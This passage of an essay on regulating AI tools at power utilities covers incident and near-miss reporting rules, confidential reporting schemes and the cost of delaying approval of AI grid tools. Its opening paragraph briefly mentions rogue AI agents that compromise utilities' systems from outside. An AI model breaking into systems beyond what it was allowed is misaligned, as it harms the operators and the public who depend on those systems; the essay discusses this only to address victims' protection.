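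Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. One voluntary practice asks developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. A utility that wants to be sure of prompt notice would need to require it by contract, but it has no contract with a developer whose agent breaks in from outside.

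### Reporting AI-related events

Under 10 CFR 50.73, a nuclear plant's owner normally has 60 days to send the NRC a written report of any serious event on a list. The list defines events by their effect on the plant, whatever the cause. If an AI tool's maintenance plan left two independent backup pumps unfit for use, the owner would probably have to report it, because one cause had disabled two safety systems. If a technician noticed the first worn pump in time, the plant might record the error only internally.

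Grid reporting also depends largely on consequences. For example, utilities must notify DOE after an uncontrolled loss of 300 MW or more that lasts at least 15 minutes. If an operator prevents such a loss by rejecting a dangerous AI schedule, nobody else may hear about it, and the same model could then make the same mistake at another utility.

Reports about AI would be most useful if they included near misses. The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA define a near miss for agents, and the National Law Review reports that developers should share such cases voluntarily with NIST and NSA. In-Q-Tel's definition of an AI incident suits energy companies better because it covers any unexpected or undesirable behaviour that causes immediate or potential harm to people or property. That would include a forecasting tool that makes a dangerous error while following all its rules.

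DOE's policy on generative AI requires staff to tell the chief AI officer about unanticipated incidents with "a legal or binding significant effect". That wording clearly covers an incorrect permit decision, but it may not cover a near miss in a control room.

A broad reporting rule could produce too many reports. A tool that checks 1,000 power lines every minute may make more than ten mistakes a day, most of them harmless. Regulators could require a report only when an error gets past at least one safeguard, or when the same flaw could affect other sites. Each report should include the model version, what the operators did and whether the fallback worked. Over time, these reports would supply some of the failure data that risk analysts lack.

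Operators may hide near misses if reporting leads to punishment. In American aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Energy regulators could copy this, but they would also have to keep some reports secret until the supplier has fixed any flaw they reveal, because publishing them earlier could help an attacker.

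### The cost of waiting

Each approval step takes time, and a tool that works can't prevent accidents until it is approved. Duane Verner of Argonne National Laboratory said in November 2026 that a new AI model had done grid calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026). A grid with 5,000 major elements has about 12.5 million possible pairs of failures. At one second each, checking them all on a single processor would take 145 days, and at 4,000 times that speed it would take 52 minutes. Control room operators could then find dangerous combinations that they now have to ignore, if the model is accurate, but MeriTalk gives no error rate.

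The right amount of testing depends on how much harm the delay would cause and what the test is likely to find. Suppose a utility's current method leads to two line overloads a year, spread across the seasons, and the assistant would prevent one of them. Suppose also that the assistant has a 10 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw, which would cause five extra overloads before anyone noticed.

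A three-month trial allows an average of 0.25 overloads that the tool would have prevented. If the trial has an 80 percent chance of finding the flaw, it prevents an average of 0.4 overloads (0.1 × 5 × 0.8), so it is worth doing. Extending the trial to a year allows another 0.75 overloads. If this raises the chance of finding the flaw to 95 percent, it prevents only about 0.08 more, so the extension does more harm than good.

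The answer depends on how much damage the flaw would do. If it would do ten times as much, the extra nine months break even. If it could black out a region, a year may be too short. A utility can also lose less by waiting if it approves the assistant early for the conditions it has handled well, as long as operators can tell when those conditions end.

Officials may still wait too long, because people will blame them for a tool that fails but seldom for an accident that a rejected tool would have prevented. The Office of Management and Budget partly addresses this by requiring impact assessments to cover the effects of both using and not using AI. A utility could adopt the same rule and require anyone who rejects the assistant to estimate how many overloads it would have prevented.
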